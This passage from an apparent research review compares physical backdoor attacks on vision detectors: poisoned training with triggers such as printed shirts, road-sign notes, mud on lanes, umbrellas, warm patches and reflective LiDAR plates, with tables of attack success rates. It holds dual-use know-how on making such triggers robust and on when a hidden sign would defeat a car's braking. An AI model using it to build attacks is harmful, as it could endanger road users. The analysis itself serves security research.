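The robust detector missed about 81% of people with an undisturbed pasted face and 60% of frames with the real shirt. Part of the gap must be because the pasted tests closely resembled the training. In both, software placed the same image file on people by the same rule, always flat and at full strength. With the real shirt, the printer, fabric, light and phone camera all changed the colours before the image reached the detector, and the saturation results suggest that this backdoor was sensitive to colour.

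In video, distance and angle can also cause problems at the same time. The renders vary distance with the wearer facing the camera, and angle at what was probably 2 m, but a person on a rooftop can be 7 m away and turned by 30 degrees. If the two causes of failure were independent, the rendered results of 83% and 75% would combine to about 62%. This is close to the filmed average only by coincidence, since nobody recorded the wearer's positions. Still, moderate losses from each factor are enough to produce a large gap between renders and video.

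The effect of folding is harder to assess because neither the pasted images nor the renders vary it. Qian and colleagues mention that folds are unavoidable on the real shirt, but non-rigid deformation appears only in the videos, where other conditions also change. The traffic-sign results of Dunnett and colleagues suggest that deformation need not be the main cause of the 21-point loss here. On a larger version of YOLOv5, their own attack, trained on squares pasted at fixed positions, succeeded on 93% of signs with a pasted square and 66% of photographed signs with a real one. That is a loss of 27 points, even though signs are flat and rigid.

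In the same comparison, an attack by Doan and colleagues that includes photographs of real triggers in its training dropped only from 54% to 51%. It started much lower, so on real signs it was still less successful than the other attack. The small loss is consistent with the idea that much of the gap comes from never training on the real object.

Some of the missing 40% may also come from frames in which the wearer had turned away and the face was out of sight. Qian and colleagues do not say whether they counted such frames.

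### Comparison with the shop-bought shirt

*Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* tested one-stage detectors that missed the wearer of the bear shirt in well over 90% of counted frames. Those videos differ from the ones here in almost everything that affects the score, so the result does not show that its backdoor was more robust than this one.

The bear shirt's colour was part of its trigger, which gave the detector a large blue area to respond to even at 10 m, while the backdoor here depended on a printed face. The detectors were different generations of YOLO, trained on different photographs. Ma and colleagues also trained on pictures of the real shirt, possibly taken in some of the places where they later filmed. Their frame counts suggest that they left out views in which the bear was hidden. If Qian and colleagues kept such views, that alone would lower their percentages.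 The distances and angles for the nine videos aren't given, so matching clips can't be picked out either.

Qian and colleagues did not attempt the comparison either. They list the earlier version of the T-shirt study in their main table but leave its row empty, saying they could not obtain its training images. To separate the effect of the training images from that of the shirt, someone would have to train the same detector twice, once on pasted copies of a print and once on photographs of people wearing it, and run both versions on the same footage.

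## Triggers on road signs, vehicles and lanes

A sticker on a road sign stays flat and in the same place on the sign, so its appearance to a camera changes only with distance, angle, light and movement. The mug that Liu and colleagues used is also rigid but looks different from each side, while a model has to learn only one face of a flat sticker. Driving makes the changes more predictable, because the camera approaches the sign along a road and the sticker grows in the picture. The vehicle has to react while it is still far enough away to do so.

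### One stop sign with a Post-it note

The first physical test of a backdoor on a road sign used a single sign. Gu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning. They pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto the signs in the poisoned images. They scaled the trigger to the sign but could not match the sign's angle, which the dataset did not record. With pasted triggers, the detector classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs.

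Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, which is its confidence in one prediction and not a success rate. The researchers did not vary the distance, angle or light, and they report no photograph of the same sign without the note. A sticker can also cause errors by covering part of a sign. When they pasted the yellow square into images, an unpoisoned detector's average accuracy fell from 90% to 82%.

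### Forty-four videos from a car and a drone

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors in the Physical World*, tested several kinds of detector on signs filmed from a moving car and on cars filmed from a drone. They released 44 videos with over 32,000 frames, nearly three times as many as in the T-shirt study. Some videos show no trigger, so other researchers can check how often a backdoored detector makes mistakes without one.

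| | Traffic signs | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Phone on the dashboard, 3840 × 2160 pixels | GoPro on a drone, 1920 × 1440 pixels |
| Camera speed | 30–80 km/h | About 20 km/h |
| Distance | 10–60 m | 20 m above the cars |
| Triggers | Blue Post-it note, flower sticker | "Target" sticker, "RGB" sticker |

The Post-it note appears at the top of the sign, at the bottom, or just outside it. Doan and colleagues sorted the videos into two lighting classes, direct sun and shade from objects such as trees. The sign videos are a better test of distance because the sticker appears six times wider at 10 m than at 60 m. The drone keeps a steady height, so the apparent size of a sticker on a car roof changes less.

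In the demonstration videos, the detector misses stop, give-way, keep-left and other signs when they carry the trigger. Doan and colleagues also show it misclassifying give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. These clips show that the effects can occur on the road, but not how often they do.

### The approach to a sign

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how many pixels wide a sign and a trigger appear to the detector. The table assumes the same 70-degree field of view, a sign 0.75 m wide and a standard 7.6 cm Post-it note. The last two columns give the time until the car reaches the sign.

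| Distance | Sign width, full frame | Note width, full frame | Note width, frame shrunk to 1280 pixels | Time left at 30 km/h | Time left at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 34 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 7.2 s | 2.7 s |
| 30 m | 69 | 7 | 2.3 | 3.6 s | 1.35 s |
| 20 m | 103 | 10 | 3.5 | 2.4 s | 0.9 s |
| 10 m | 206 | 21 | 6.9 | 1.2 s | 0.45 s |

The sign is about ten times as wide as the note at every distance, so a detector can probably recognise the sign before it can make out the note. The backdoor cannot hide the sign until the detector can make out the note. Dunnett and colleagues' training rules imposed a similar limit. They made each pasted trigger a tenth as wide as the sign's shorter side and discarded triggers under 4 pixels, so no sign less than 40 pixels across carried a trigger. With the camera assumed here, a sign is 40 pixels across in the full frame at about 51 m.

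Whether the early interval matters depends on when the vehicle has to act. A car at 80 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, travels about 46 m before it stops. If it detects a stop sign at 55 m and retains that detection, a backdoor that starts working at 40 m is too late to keep it from braking in time. If the backdoor hides the sign until 40 m, the car overshoots even if it detects the sign in every later frame. At 30 km/h the same car needs only about 9 m to stop, so the backdoor would have to hide the sign for much longer, though the note would be much easier to see at close range.

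An attack success rate (ASR) averaged over all frames does not account for this deadline. At constant speed the frames are spread evenly over distance, so 60% of those filmed between 60 m and 10 m come from beyond 30 m. The average also leaves out the order of the failures, which affects how long a sign stays hidden. If a backdoor with an ASR of 95% failed independently in each frame, it would have only a 36% chance of hiding a sign through 20 frames in a row, which is two thirds of a second at 30 frames per second. Failures probably cluster because neighbouring frames are so alike, and this would make unbroken runs more likely. To measure the threat to a vehicle, one would count the approaches in which the sign stayed hidden until the braking point.

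Viewing angle is a smaller problem on this kind of approach than it was for the T-shirts. If the sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path and faces straight down the road, the viewing angle is 3 degrees from head-on at 60 m and 17 degrees at 10 m. At 17 degrees, the note appears only 4% narrower than it does head-on.

Motion blur gets worse as the car approaches, because a nearby sign moves across the picture faster than a distant one. At 80 km/h, with the shutter open for a sixtieth of a second, the blur covers about a quarter of the note's width at 60 m and one and a half times its width at 10 m. In bright sun the shutter might open for only a thousandth of a second, and the blur at 10 m would then be 9% of the note's width. The backdoor could therefore be less likely to work on a shaded sign passed at speed than either shade or speed alone would suggest.

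### Pasted squares and real notes

Doan and colleagues report that digitally poisoning training images works against classifiers but does not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors. They describe their own method, MORPHING, as "remarkably successful" with physical triggers. They also found the defences they tested inadequate.

Dunnett and colleagues describe how MORPHING adds objects to empty parts of the training images, using a curated collection that includes pictures of real triggers. The detector then learns the sticker's colours and edges as a camera captures them, rather than learning a perfect square of one colour. The method needs such a collection and scenes with enough empty space.

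Their re-test is an independent check on both claims. They trained four detectors on a public set of traffic-sign photographs and tested them on Doan's physical signs, which carry the blue note at the top, the bottom or both. These positions match folders in the released video set, so the test images probably come from the same footage. Each cell below gives the ASR in percent, first with a pasted square and then with a real note. "Simple" poisoning pastes in the trigger and removes the sign's box or changes its label.

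| Detector | Sign vanishes, simple | Sign vanishes, MORPHING | Sign misread, simple | Sign misread, MORPHING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0 / 14.5 | 13.2 / 15.2 | 93.3 / 79.8 | 60.0 / 76.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.2 / 0.5 | 12.9 / 7.7 | 95.7 / 94.1 | 70.6 / 75.7 |
| DINO | 94.4 / 70.3 | 64.3 / 54.9 | 94.1 / 79.8 | 22.3 / 42.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1 / 35.5 | 54.4 / 50.7 | 96.6 / 82.1 | 66.4 / 73.7 |

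MORPHING transferred well from pasted to real triggers. In attacks meant to make the detector misread the sign, it worked better with real notes than with pasted squares on all four detectors, as one would expect if it had learned what the real sticker looks like. Simple poisoning did worse with the real notes in every case.

For vanishing signs, Doan's claim about simple poisoning mostly holds, except with DINO, where 70% of the real signs still vanished. The reasons differ between the other detectors. FCOS and YOLOv5 learned to ignore signs with a pasted square but often detected signs with a real note, so the backdoor often failed to carry over to the physical world. Faster R-CNN barely learned the backdoor, so there was little effect to lose in the physical test. Dunnett and colleagues attribute the general difficulty of making objects vanish to the large number of background predictions,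 among which a few poisoned objects have little influence. Ma and colleagues gave a related explanation for Faster R-CNN's resistance to the T-shirt.

The claim does not hold for misread signs in this re-test. Simple poisoning made the detectors output the attacker's label for 80% to 94% of signs with real notes. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, the attack often only partly succeeded, because 81% and 99% of the signs also kept a box with the correct label, leaving the vehicle with two contradictory readings. On DINO and YOLOv5, only 22% kept the correct label, so the wrong label usually replaced the right one.

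The two groups may disagree because they trained their detectors differently. Dunnett and colleagues also had to adapt MORPHING to hide every type of sign, and the adapted version may be weaker than the original. So its low scores for making signs vanish, even with pasted squares, are not strong evidence against Doan's results.

Faster R-CNN, which scored 0.5%, had hardly any backdoor and found 99.5% of the signs with real notes. Ordinary misses must therefore be rare on these images, at least for this detector, so the higher scores in the table are unlikely to come from signs that were hard to see. The result also suggests that few of the test signs were at distances where a sign is barely recognisable, which is where a small note should fail first. Dunnett and colleagues report separate results for each detector, and for fixed and random trigger positions in training, but they pool distance,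 angle and light, so the test cannot be used to rank those factors.

The notes' blue colour may have lowered the scores slightly. Dunnett and colleagues also tested green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares, pasted into images, on two detectors, and blue had the lowest ASR in all four comparisons.

### Traffic cones and mud in lane detection

A lane detector outputs each lane marking as a series of points, which a car can use to steer between the lines. Han and colleagues introduced the first physical backdoor against a lane detector in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022). They used traffic cones as the trigger and tested the attack on large datasets and physical vehicles.

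Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, objected that the cones had a fixed arrangement and that the attack assumed a fixed viewpoint. A cone's position in the image changes constantly as a car drives past. They instead used mud as the trigger, represented by a scatter of brown pixels with no fixed shape, which they placed at random positions in the training images. They also trained with versions of the trigger that included the effects of sunlight, shadow, rain and snow.

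They compared the two triggers on 2,782 road images, using software to change one condition at a time. The attack was meant to shift every lane 60 pixels sideways. ASR here is the share of lane points that the detector placed within 20 pixels of the attacker's intended position, so it is not comparable with the share of frames in which a person or sign disappears. The table shows percentages averaged over four lane detectors.

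| Condition changed | Traffic cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 93 |
| Position | 57 | 81 |
| Shape | 82 | 93 |
| Viewpoint | 62 | 93 |
| Size | 88 | 88 |
| Sunlight | 53 | 92 |
| Shadow | 56 | 93 |
| Rain | 78 | 92 |
| Snow | 62 | 92 |

An inactive backdoor seems to score about 53% on this scale, for reasons the paper does not explain. Zhang and colleagues also tested a white square in the corner of the picture, which one of the four detectors apparently never learned. That detector scored 52.6% with the square exactly as in training and about 53% under every change. If 53% means no effect, sunlight disabled the cones completely, and moving them or adding shadow left them with almost no effect. The mud lost about 30% of its effect when it moved and very little under the other changes.

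The result for position matters most for driving. A cone moves through many parts of the image as the car approaches, so a backdoor that worked only when the cone was in one part would work only briefly. A car that follows its lane constantly adjusts its steering, so a brief error might not take it far off course.

The comparison favours the mud, because its training covered random positions, varied shapes and all four kinds of weather in the test, while the cones had one size and one position. It is therefore stronger evidence that varied training helps than that mud is a better trigger than cones. A further test separated the two parts of the method. Compared with a brown square in a fixed place, shapeless mud at random positions raised the average ASR from 72% to 91% under changes of position, shape, viewpoint and size. Under changes of weather and light, it raised ASR only from 75% to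 84%, and adding the weather effects to the training brought it to 92%. Each kind of variety in training helped mainly with the matching kind of change in testing, as the CIFAR-10 experiments also suggested.

The same caution applies to the scores for other attacks. Attacks meant to straighten curved lanes scored 86% to 95% with every trigger, probably because most lanes already look straight. Attacks meant to remove all lanes averaged 91% to 97% on the four detectors with mud as the trigger, and 34% to 47% with cones.

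A car might also respond to ordinary mud that no attacker put there. Ten pictures of mud that were not in the training data activated the backdoor about as well as the artificial patterns did. The backdoored detectors' clean accuracy stayed within about two points of normal, but that is weak evidence about this risk if few of the test images show a muddy road or lens.

### A robot car at walking pace or less

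Zhang and colleagues also put a backdoored lane detector on a small robot car and let the car steer itself along a straight model road indoors. They placed A4-sized stickers of mud on the road or dirtied up to a tenth of the camera lens. They counted an attack as successful if the robot left its lane, and the table gives the success rate over 20 runs per cell.

| Camera and light | Clean road and lens | Mud sticker on road | Dirt on lens |
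|---|---|---|---|
| Level, about 100 lux | 5 | 95 | 85 |
| Tilted down 30°, about 100 lux | 5 | 90 | 85 |
| Level, about 1,000 lux | 10 | 90 | 75 |

Counting runs suits driving better than counting frames, because a run succeeds only if the errors last long enough to move the vehicle off course. The mud's effect is far larger than chance would explain, but chance could explain the differences between camera angles and light levels, because a single run changes the success rate by five percentage points.

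The backdoor may not have caused all of the effect. The comparison runs used a clean road and a clean lens, so they do not show whether a large sticker or a dirty lens would also have confused a detector without a backdoor. Running an unpoisoned detector on the same stickers would have tested this.

The conditions were also mild. The robot drove at 1 km/h, so it moved less than a centimetre between frames at 30 frames per second, compared with about 74 cm for a car at 80 km/h. The brighter setting, a thousand lux, is about as bright as a very well-lit office and about a hundredth as bright as direct sunlight, so it did not reproduce the glare that stopped the cones from working in the simulated images.

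Dirt on the lens moves with the camera, so it keeps the same size and position in the image for the whole drive, unaffected by changes in distance or viewing angle. It still did slightly worse than the stickers, perhaps because a spot so close to the lens is badly out of focus, though a difference of one to three runs in each row could also be due to chance.

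## Triggers made of object positions, heat and reflective material

Glare, distance or a turned body can spoil triggers that rely on a visible pattern, such as shirt prints, stickers and mud. One group of researchers instead used the position of an umbrella relative to the person holding it, another used warmth detected by a thermal camera, and a third used how strongly a painted plate reflects laser pulses. Each of these triggers avoids some of the weaknesses of a print but depends on conditions that hardly affect a print.

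### A person under an umbrella

In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The researchers define this relation by the positions of the two bounding boxes, measured from the top left corner of the picture:

$$\text{top}_u < \text{top}_p < \text{bottom}_u, \qquad \text{left}_u < \text{left}_p, \qquad \text{right}_p < \text{right}_u$$

Here $u$ is the umbrella and $p$ the person. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the umbrella must extend past the person on both sides. If the pair moves away from the camera, both boxes shrink by the same factor and the inequalities still hold. A change in light does not move the boxes. When the person turns, a round umbrella keeps its outline, whereas a print on the chest narrows and disappears. A steep downward view is harder because the canopy hides most of the person.

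The researchers searched the labels of COCO and found 3,645 such pairs in 1,779 of its 118,287 training images, or 1.5%. They then either relabeled the person as a "stop sign" or deleted the person's box, without adding or editing any photographs.

The detector receives only pixels as input, not the inequalities or any boxes, so it has to learn what a person under an umbrella looks like. YOLOv3 makes predictions on several grids, and on the 40-by-40 grid the researchers found a high probability of "stop sign" only at the triggered person. The finer 80-by-80 grid showed no such response, which they suggest is because each cell responds to an area too small to contain both the person and the umbrella. The backdoor therefore still depends on what the camera records, but darkness or blur would stop it only by obscuring a whole person or umbrella.

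### Nine umbrella videos

The researchers filmed nine videos on an iPhone 13 at 60 frames per second. They report 17,100 frames in total, although the counts in their tables add up to 17,000. In the first six clips the umbrella stays overhead. In the last three it moves in and out of the defined position, and the frames listed below are those in which it is in that position. Each cell gives the ASR in percent, first for mislabelling the person and then for hiding them.

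| Clip | Frames | Light | Distance | Angle | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,920 | Indoors | 1–11 m | −90° to 90° | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 100 |
| 2 | 660 | Backlit corridor | 4–12 m | 0° | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 3 | 720 | Strong sunlight | 3–9 m | −45° to 90° | 99.6 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 |
| 4 | 660 | Shade and strong sunlight | 4–8 m | 0° | 99.9 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 |
| 5 | 1,140 | Indoors | 5.5 m | −180° to 180° | 99.9 / 100 | 95.7 / 96.5 |
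| 6 | 780 | Indoors | 1–17 m | 0° | 98.7 / 98.3 | 99.5 / 96.4 |
| 7 | 3,732 | Indoors | 5.5 m | 0° | 98.8 / 96.7 | 99.1 / 97.1 |
| 8, another person | 1,201 | Indoors | 5.5 m | 0° | 99.4 / 96.5 | 98.1 / 98.8 |
| 9, another umbrella | 2,988 | Indoors | 5.5 m | 0° | 95.7 / 93.0 | 92.5 / 91.9 |

Over the first six clips, every combination of detector and attack averaged more than 98%. When the umbrella moved, the averages were between 95.4% and 98.0%. The researchers also attacked both objects at once on YOLOv3. Mislabelling both succeeded in 99.99% of frames on average, and hiding both succeeded in 95.41%.

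Clip 5 shows the clearest advantage over a shirt. The person turns all the way round, and the backdoor still works in at least 95.7% of frames, including those filmed from behind. The researchers say that extreme angles and long range lower the success rate by only 5%, and the largest drop in the table is 4.3 percentage points. But no clip combines extreme angles with long range, because the distance is fixed in clip 5 and the person faces the camera in clip 6.

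The paper gives no clean miss rate, and an umbrella can hide part of a person from any detector. The mislabelling results are therefore more convincing, because an ordinary error would rarely turn a person into a stop sign. Clips 7 to 9 also provide a useful control, with 3,199 frames that show the umbrella outside the defined position. YOLOv3 missed the person in at most 1.4% of these frames in any clip, so an umbrella's presence alone does not explain the attack.

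The geometry of the relation is a less certain explanation for the robustness. The poisoned images are ordinary photographs of many people and umbrellas, taken in different places and presumably from many angles. Varied training also made other triggers more robust, including the small square on CIFAR-10 and the mud on the road. An umbrella is also large. With the camera assumed earlier, a 1 m wide umbrella at 17 m covers about 27 pixels of a 640-pixel input, while a 0.3 m shirt print covers about eight. Training a second detector on equally varied photographs to respond to a single large object would show how much the relation itself contributes.

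### Accidental activation

A relational trigger can also fail because of how people hold the object. In clip 9, the backdoor failed most often when the umbrella was near the edge of the defined range. It also activated when the umbrella was outside the range, with YOLOv8 mislabelling the person in 10.99% of those frames (about 90 frames, or 1.5 seconds of video). The researchers tested changes in the umbrella's position only indoors, at 5.5 m, with the person facing the camera, so the effect of combining them with glare or distance is unknown.

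Strangers would also often activate this backdoor by accident. An attacker who only changes labels needs a relation between objects that is already common in the training data, and the attack became reliable only when more than 0.9% of the training images were poisoned. A relation that common in photographs will also be common on the street. On a rainy day, a car with this detector could overlook every pedestrian with an open umbrella, even with no attacker present.

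The usual score, mAP, can fail to reveal this backdoor even though the clean test images contain the trigger, which would normally expose it. If the 5,000 COCO validation images include the relation as often as the training images do, about 75 of them show it, affecting roughly 150 people. The set has about 11,000 labelled people, and mAP averages over 80 classes, so missing all 150 would lower mAP by only about 0.02 points. The accuracy of the backdoored detectors fell by at most 0.9 points, and they also evaded three existing defences.

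### Overlapping objects

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler relation, in which one object's box overlaps another's. The attack interferes with non-maximum suppression, the step that keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes. In one example, the detector finds a pedestrian and a car normally while they are apart. When their boxes overlap enough, it keeps the car's box and discards the pedestrian's.

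*Phantom* reports that the attack hid 81.5% to 87.7% of target objects in COCO images from four recent YOLO detectors, and about 95% to 97% in PASCAL VOC images. The COCO percentages all fit whole numbers out of 65, so that test was probably small. In the supplement, Huo and colleagues show outdoor examples with real cars and pedestrians and describe the disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances, but they give no success rates for these examples. They also acknowledge that the attack is "highly sensitive to the size of the trigger and its location".

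This is because the relative size of the two objects limits their IoU before distance or light has any effect. Suppose a person's box is 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, and the car behind them fills a box 500 wide and 300 tall. Even with the person entirely in front of the car, the IoU is only 30,000/150,000, or 0.2. If half of the person extends past the end of the car, the IoU drops to 0.09.

The camera's position matters more for this trigger than for the umbrella. An umbrella and its holder are at the same distance from the camera, so they shift together in the picture when the camera moves. If a person stands 5 m from the camera and a car is 10 m away, moving the camera 1 m sideways shifts the person by about 274 pixels and the car by 137. The difference of 137 pixels is the full width of a half-metre-wide person 5 m away, which is enough to create or end the overlap. Overlap also occurs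 by chance even more often than umbrellas do, because pedestrians often pass in front of parked cars.

The attack has no effect on DETR, which does not use non-maximum suppression, so the choice of detector can matter more for this trigger than anything in the scene.

### Warm patches in thermal images

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. They don't need visible light, so darkness, shadow and glare affect them much less than they affect ordinary cameras. A shirt print is usually almost invisible to them, because the ink and the surrounding cloth have about the same temperature and emit infrared about equally well.

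Yin, Lou and colleagues presented the first backdoor attacks on thermal detectors in *Physical Backdoor* (2024). One kind affects the object that carries the trigger. The other affects any object within a certain range of it, so the detector could miss a person or car because of something warm nearby. The abstract gives a best attack success rate (ASR) of 98.21% with triggers edited into images. With real triggers, filmed by a thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park, the best ASR was 98.38%. In the best case, then, a real warm object can activate the backdoor reliably, but the paper gives no ranges of distance or angle for the physical tests.

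A thermal image usually shows temperature as brightness. In nearly every image in the datasets that Yin and colleagues used, brightness runs from 0 at the coldest point in view to 255 at the hottest. A trigger's brightness therefore depends on the coldest and hottest points in the scene as well as its own temperature. If a street ranges from 20 °C to 60 °C, a patch at 50 °C has a brightness of about 191, assuming an even scale. If something at 100 °C then enters the view, such as an exhaust pipe, the patch's brightness drops to about 96, although its temperature has not changed.

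In *Physical Backdoor*, triggers in the middle of the brightness scale made the detector worse on clean images, probably because many ordinary surfaces look like them. The researchers also trained six detectors, one for each of six brightness levels, and tested each on all six levels. Some levels transferred better than others, so a change in temperature can weaken a backdoor much as resizing a printed trigger does. They filmed the physical tests at 30 to 32 °C, so cold weather is untested. Sunlight also matters indirectly, because it heats the trigger and its surroundings.

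The table shows how trigger size affected digital attacks. Size is the share of the object's bounding box that the trigger covers, and the last column gives the change in clean accuracy on people, in percentage points.

| Share of the box | ASR (%) | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 97.98 | −0.6 |
| 8% | 97.05 | −1.5 |
| 4% | 97.87 | −5.6 |
| 2% | 97.85 | −17.5 |
| 1% | 98.09 | −36.0 |

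ASR barely changed, but the smallest trigger made the detector much worse at finding ordinary people, probably because a tiny grey patch has too little detail to distinguish it from other warm spots. A user who checked clean accuracy would immediately notice the 36-point loss. Clean accuracy differs from row to row, so each row must come from a separately trained detector. The table therefore does not show what happens when a detector trained on one trigger size is tested on another. A change in distance would test this if the trigger were separate from the object.

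Triggers designed for colour images did much worse. An adapted version of BadDet, which Qian and colleagues also used for comparison, hid 45.35% of thermal targets, compared with 98.54% for the temperature-based trigger. For mislabelling, the rates were 29.72% and 97.09%.

Material matters because two surfaces at the same temperature can emit different amounts of infrared. Shiny metal emits little and mostly reflects the radiation of its surroundings, so it can look cold on a hot car. *Physical Backdoor* lists material among the factors that affect a thermal trigger, along with temperature, size and concealment. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) demonstrates this with aluminium film stickers 0.08 mm thick, which change how well the car's surface emits infrared without heating or cooling it. These stickers are adversarial patches, but the same physics would apply to a backdoor trigger.

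Yin and colleagues trained detectors to respond to a trigger only when its brightness fell within a chosen range, so heating or cooling the object could activate or deactivate the backdoor. *FRBAT* (2026) similarly marks traffic signs with a fluorescent pattern that appears only under a particular light.

### Laser pulses and point clouds

LiDAR measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Each returning pulse adds a point to a three-dimensional map called a point cloud, with an intensity value for the pulse's strength. Since the sensor supplies its own light, it works at night and shadows hardly affect it. It doesn't record colour, so the design of a printed sticker matters only if the inks reflect the laser differently.

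The number of LiDAR points on an object falls quickly with distance because the pulses spread apart. If neighbouring pulses are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, a plate 0.3 m wide and 0.2 m tall receives about 98 pulses at 5 m, 25 at 10 m and 6 at 20 m. Doubling the distance cuts both the LiDAR points on an object and its pixels in a photograph to a quarter, but a small object starts with far fewer points than pixels.

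A surface returns less light to the sensor as it tilts away. A mirror tilted by 10 degrees reflects the pulse 20 degrees away from the sensor, which may receive nothing. A matte surface scatters the pulse in many directions, so some light returns from almost any angle, but a simple matte surface turned by 60 degrees returns only half as much as one facing the sensor. Fewer pulses also hit the tilted surface because it looks narrower from the sensor.

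In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) chose titanium dioxide, a white pigment that scatters light strongly, as the trigger material with these effects in mind. They used it on a flat plate fixed to a car's rear window, where it stands out because the surrounding glass returns few pulses.

They simulated the plate's points in the training data. To imitate distance, they made the number of points across and down the plate inversely proportional to its distance, with a minimum so that it never vanished. To imitate reflection, they started from a standard formula for rough surfaces and averaged out the angles, which left

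$$I \approx \frac{\rho}{\pi}\left(A + \frac{4B}{3\pi}\right)$$

where $I$ is the simulated intensity, $\rho$ is the share of light that the material scatters, and $A$ and $B$ depend on its roughness. The result contains no angle, so it gives the same intensity from every direction, about 0.26 with the paper's values for titanium dioxide. This saves the attacker from having to know the angle in every training scene, but it doesn't reproduce the real change in intensity as a car turns.

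### The 93.5% for LiDAR detectors

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained four detectors on KITTI, a public driving dataset, with 15% of the training data poisoned. They tested them on real recordings of a car with the physical plate. Three use LiDAR alone, and the fourth, MVX-Net, combines it with a camera. The ASRs were 93.87%, 94.00%, 90.23% and 95.91%, and the headline figure of 93.5% is their average. The attack was meant to shrink the box around the car, so the figure does not mean that the detectors missed 93.5% of cars.

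The researchers collected about 500 real samples in total, but the attack success rates probably rest on far fewer, because most of the main results match whole numbers out of 49. The rate was 91.67% from the left, 88.88% from straight behind and 96.42% from the right, which match 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28. Together these make 46 of 49, or 93.87%, exactly the overall result for the LiDAR detector VoxelNet. With 49 samples, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 98%.

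These numbers show no sign that direction mattered, but a single sample in the straight view changes the ASR by 11 points. The paper does not give the angles in degrees, and it sorts distance only into close, medium and far, with ASRs of 100%, 80% and 100%. If sparse points were the main problem, the far group should have done worst. When the researchers removed the distance adjustment from the training simulation, the three rates fell to 69%, 30% and 69%. The adjustment seems to help, though the matching rates at close and far range are odd, and the groups may be very small.

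The material tests are more informative. Before the experiment, Chaturvedi and colleagues scored each material by a weighted sum of its mirror-like and matte reflection. The table compares these scores with the attack success rate (ASR) of real triggers.

| Material | Predicted score | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 0.26 | 95.91 |
| Aluminium | 0.21 | 37.25 |
| Copper | 0.20 | 78.43 |
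| White paper | 0.17 | 46.05 |

The formula correctly predicted the best material but misranked the others. Aluminium scored second but did worse than paper, while copper, with nearly the same score as aluminium, worked twice as often. Aluminium may have failed because it reflected light away from the sensor like a mirror, but copper should have had the same problem. It is also unclear why white paper's ASR was less than half that of titanium dioxide, since by the study's own figures paper scatters 75% of the light and titanium dioxide 95%. Material clearly affects how well the trigger works, but the formula only partly explains why.

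The simulated intensity may also matter less than the formula suggests. On MVX-Net, giving the training points random intensities produced an ASR of 91.83%, only about two of 49 samples below the physically based version. A fixed intensity of 0.5 produced 79.59%. Random values may have worked nearly as well because they expose the detector to a wide range of returns.

A plate can also disturb a detector that has no backdoor, by adding points where glass normally returns few. Chaturvedi and colleagues do not report testing the plate on a detector without a backdoor. They re-implemented two earlier attacks on the LiDAR-only detectors with the same style of trigger, and the lowest ASR was 34.29%. The plate alone probably accounts for no more than that on that detector, so the backdoor itself probably has a large effect.

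The attack hid the car completely in 95.33% of cases on VoxelNet, but in only 58.33% on MVX-Net. A likely reason is that the camera still showed an ordinary car. The mAP on triggered samples nevertheless fell by 99.77%, another case in which a near-zero mAP did not mean that nearly all the objects had vanished.

Rain, dust and wear are new problems for a trigger that works by reflection. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that titanium dioxide stays reflective when wet because it repels water. They support this with an equation but report no separate success rates for wet or dirty plates.

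Other LiDAR triggers have not yet been tested physically. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) made a detector mistake 73% of pedestrians and cyclists for cars by using software to insert a cluster of points into KITTI scenes. They describe a practical physical version as an open question. Pedestrians and cyclists return far fewer points than cars, and the test inserted 1,000 points at every distance, whereas a real object would return fewer as it moved away.

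## How the five factors compare across the experiments

The experiments differ in almost everything that affects an attack success rate (ASR), including what counts as a success. The table compares the main experiments. Its ASR column gives the lowest and highest results for single clips, settings or groups. Where researchers compared two versions of an attack, the column uses results for the more robust one.

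| Trigger and study | Model | Test | Distance | Angle | Light | Shape and movement | ASR (%) | Clean miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear T-shirt, Ma and colleagues | Three one-stage detectors | 18 scored videos | 0–10 m | Full turn | Dark to bright sun | Worn cloth, walking pace | 83–100 | Not given |
| Face on a T-shirt, Qian and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 3D renders | 2–12 m | 0–60° | Six lamp settings | Folds not varied | 29–100 | 0–8 |
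| Face on a T-shirt, Qian and colleagues | YOLOv5 | Nine videos | Not given | Not given | Sun and rain | Worn cloth | 36–78 | 0.6–5 |
| Umbrella overhead, *CIS-BA* | YOLOv3, YOLOv8 | Nine videos | 1–17 m | Full turn | Indoors to strong sun | Rigid, person moving | 92–100 | Not given |
| Pasted trigger, Liu and colleagues | DETR | Edited images | 10–100 pixels wide | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied | Under 10 to 87 | Not given |
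| Blue note on road signs, Dunnett and colleagues | Four detectors | Photographs | Probably 10–60 m | Not given | Sun and shade | Rigid, camera in a moving car | 0.5–70 vanished, 42–94 misread | Not given |
| Worn accessories, Wenger and colleagues | Three face recognisers | Photographs | Not given | Mostly frontal | Indoors and outdoors | Mostly rigid | 58–100 | Not given |
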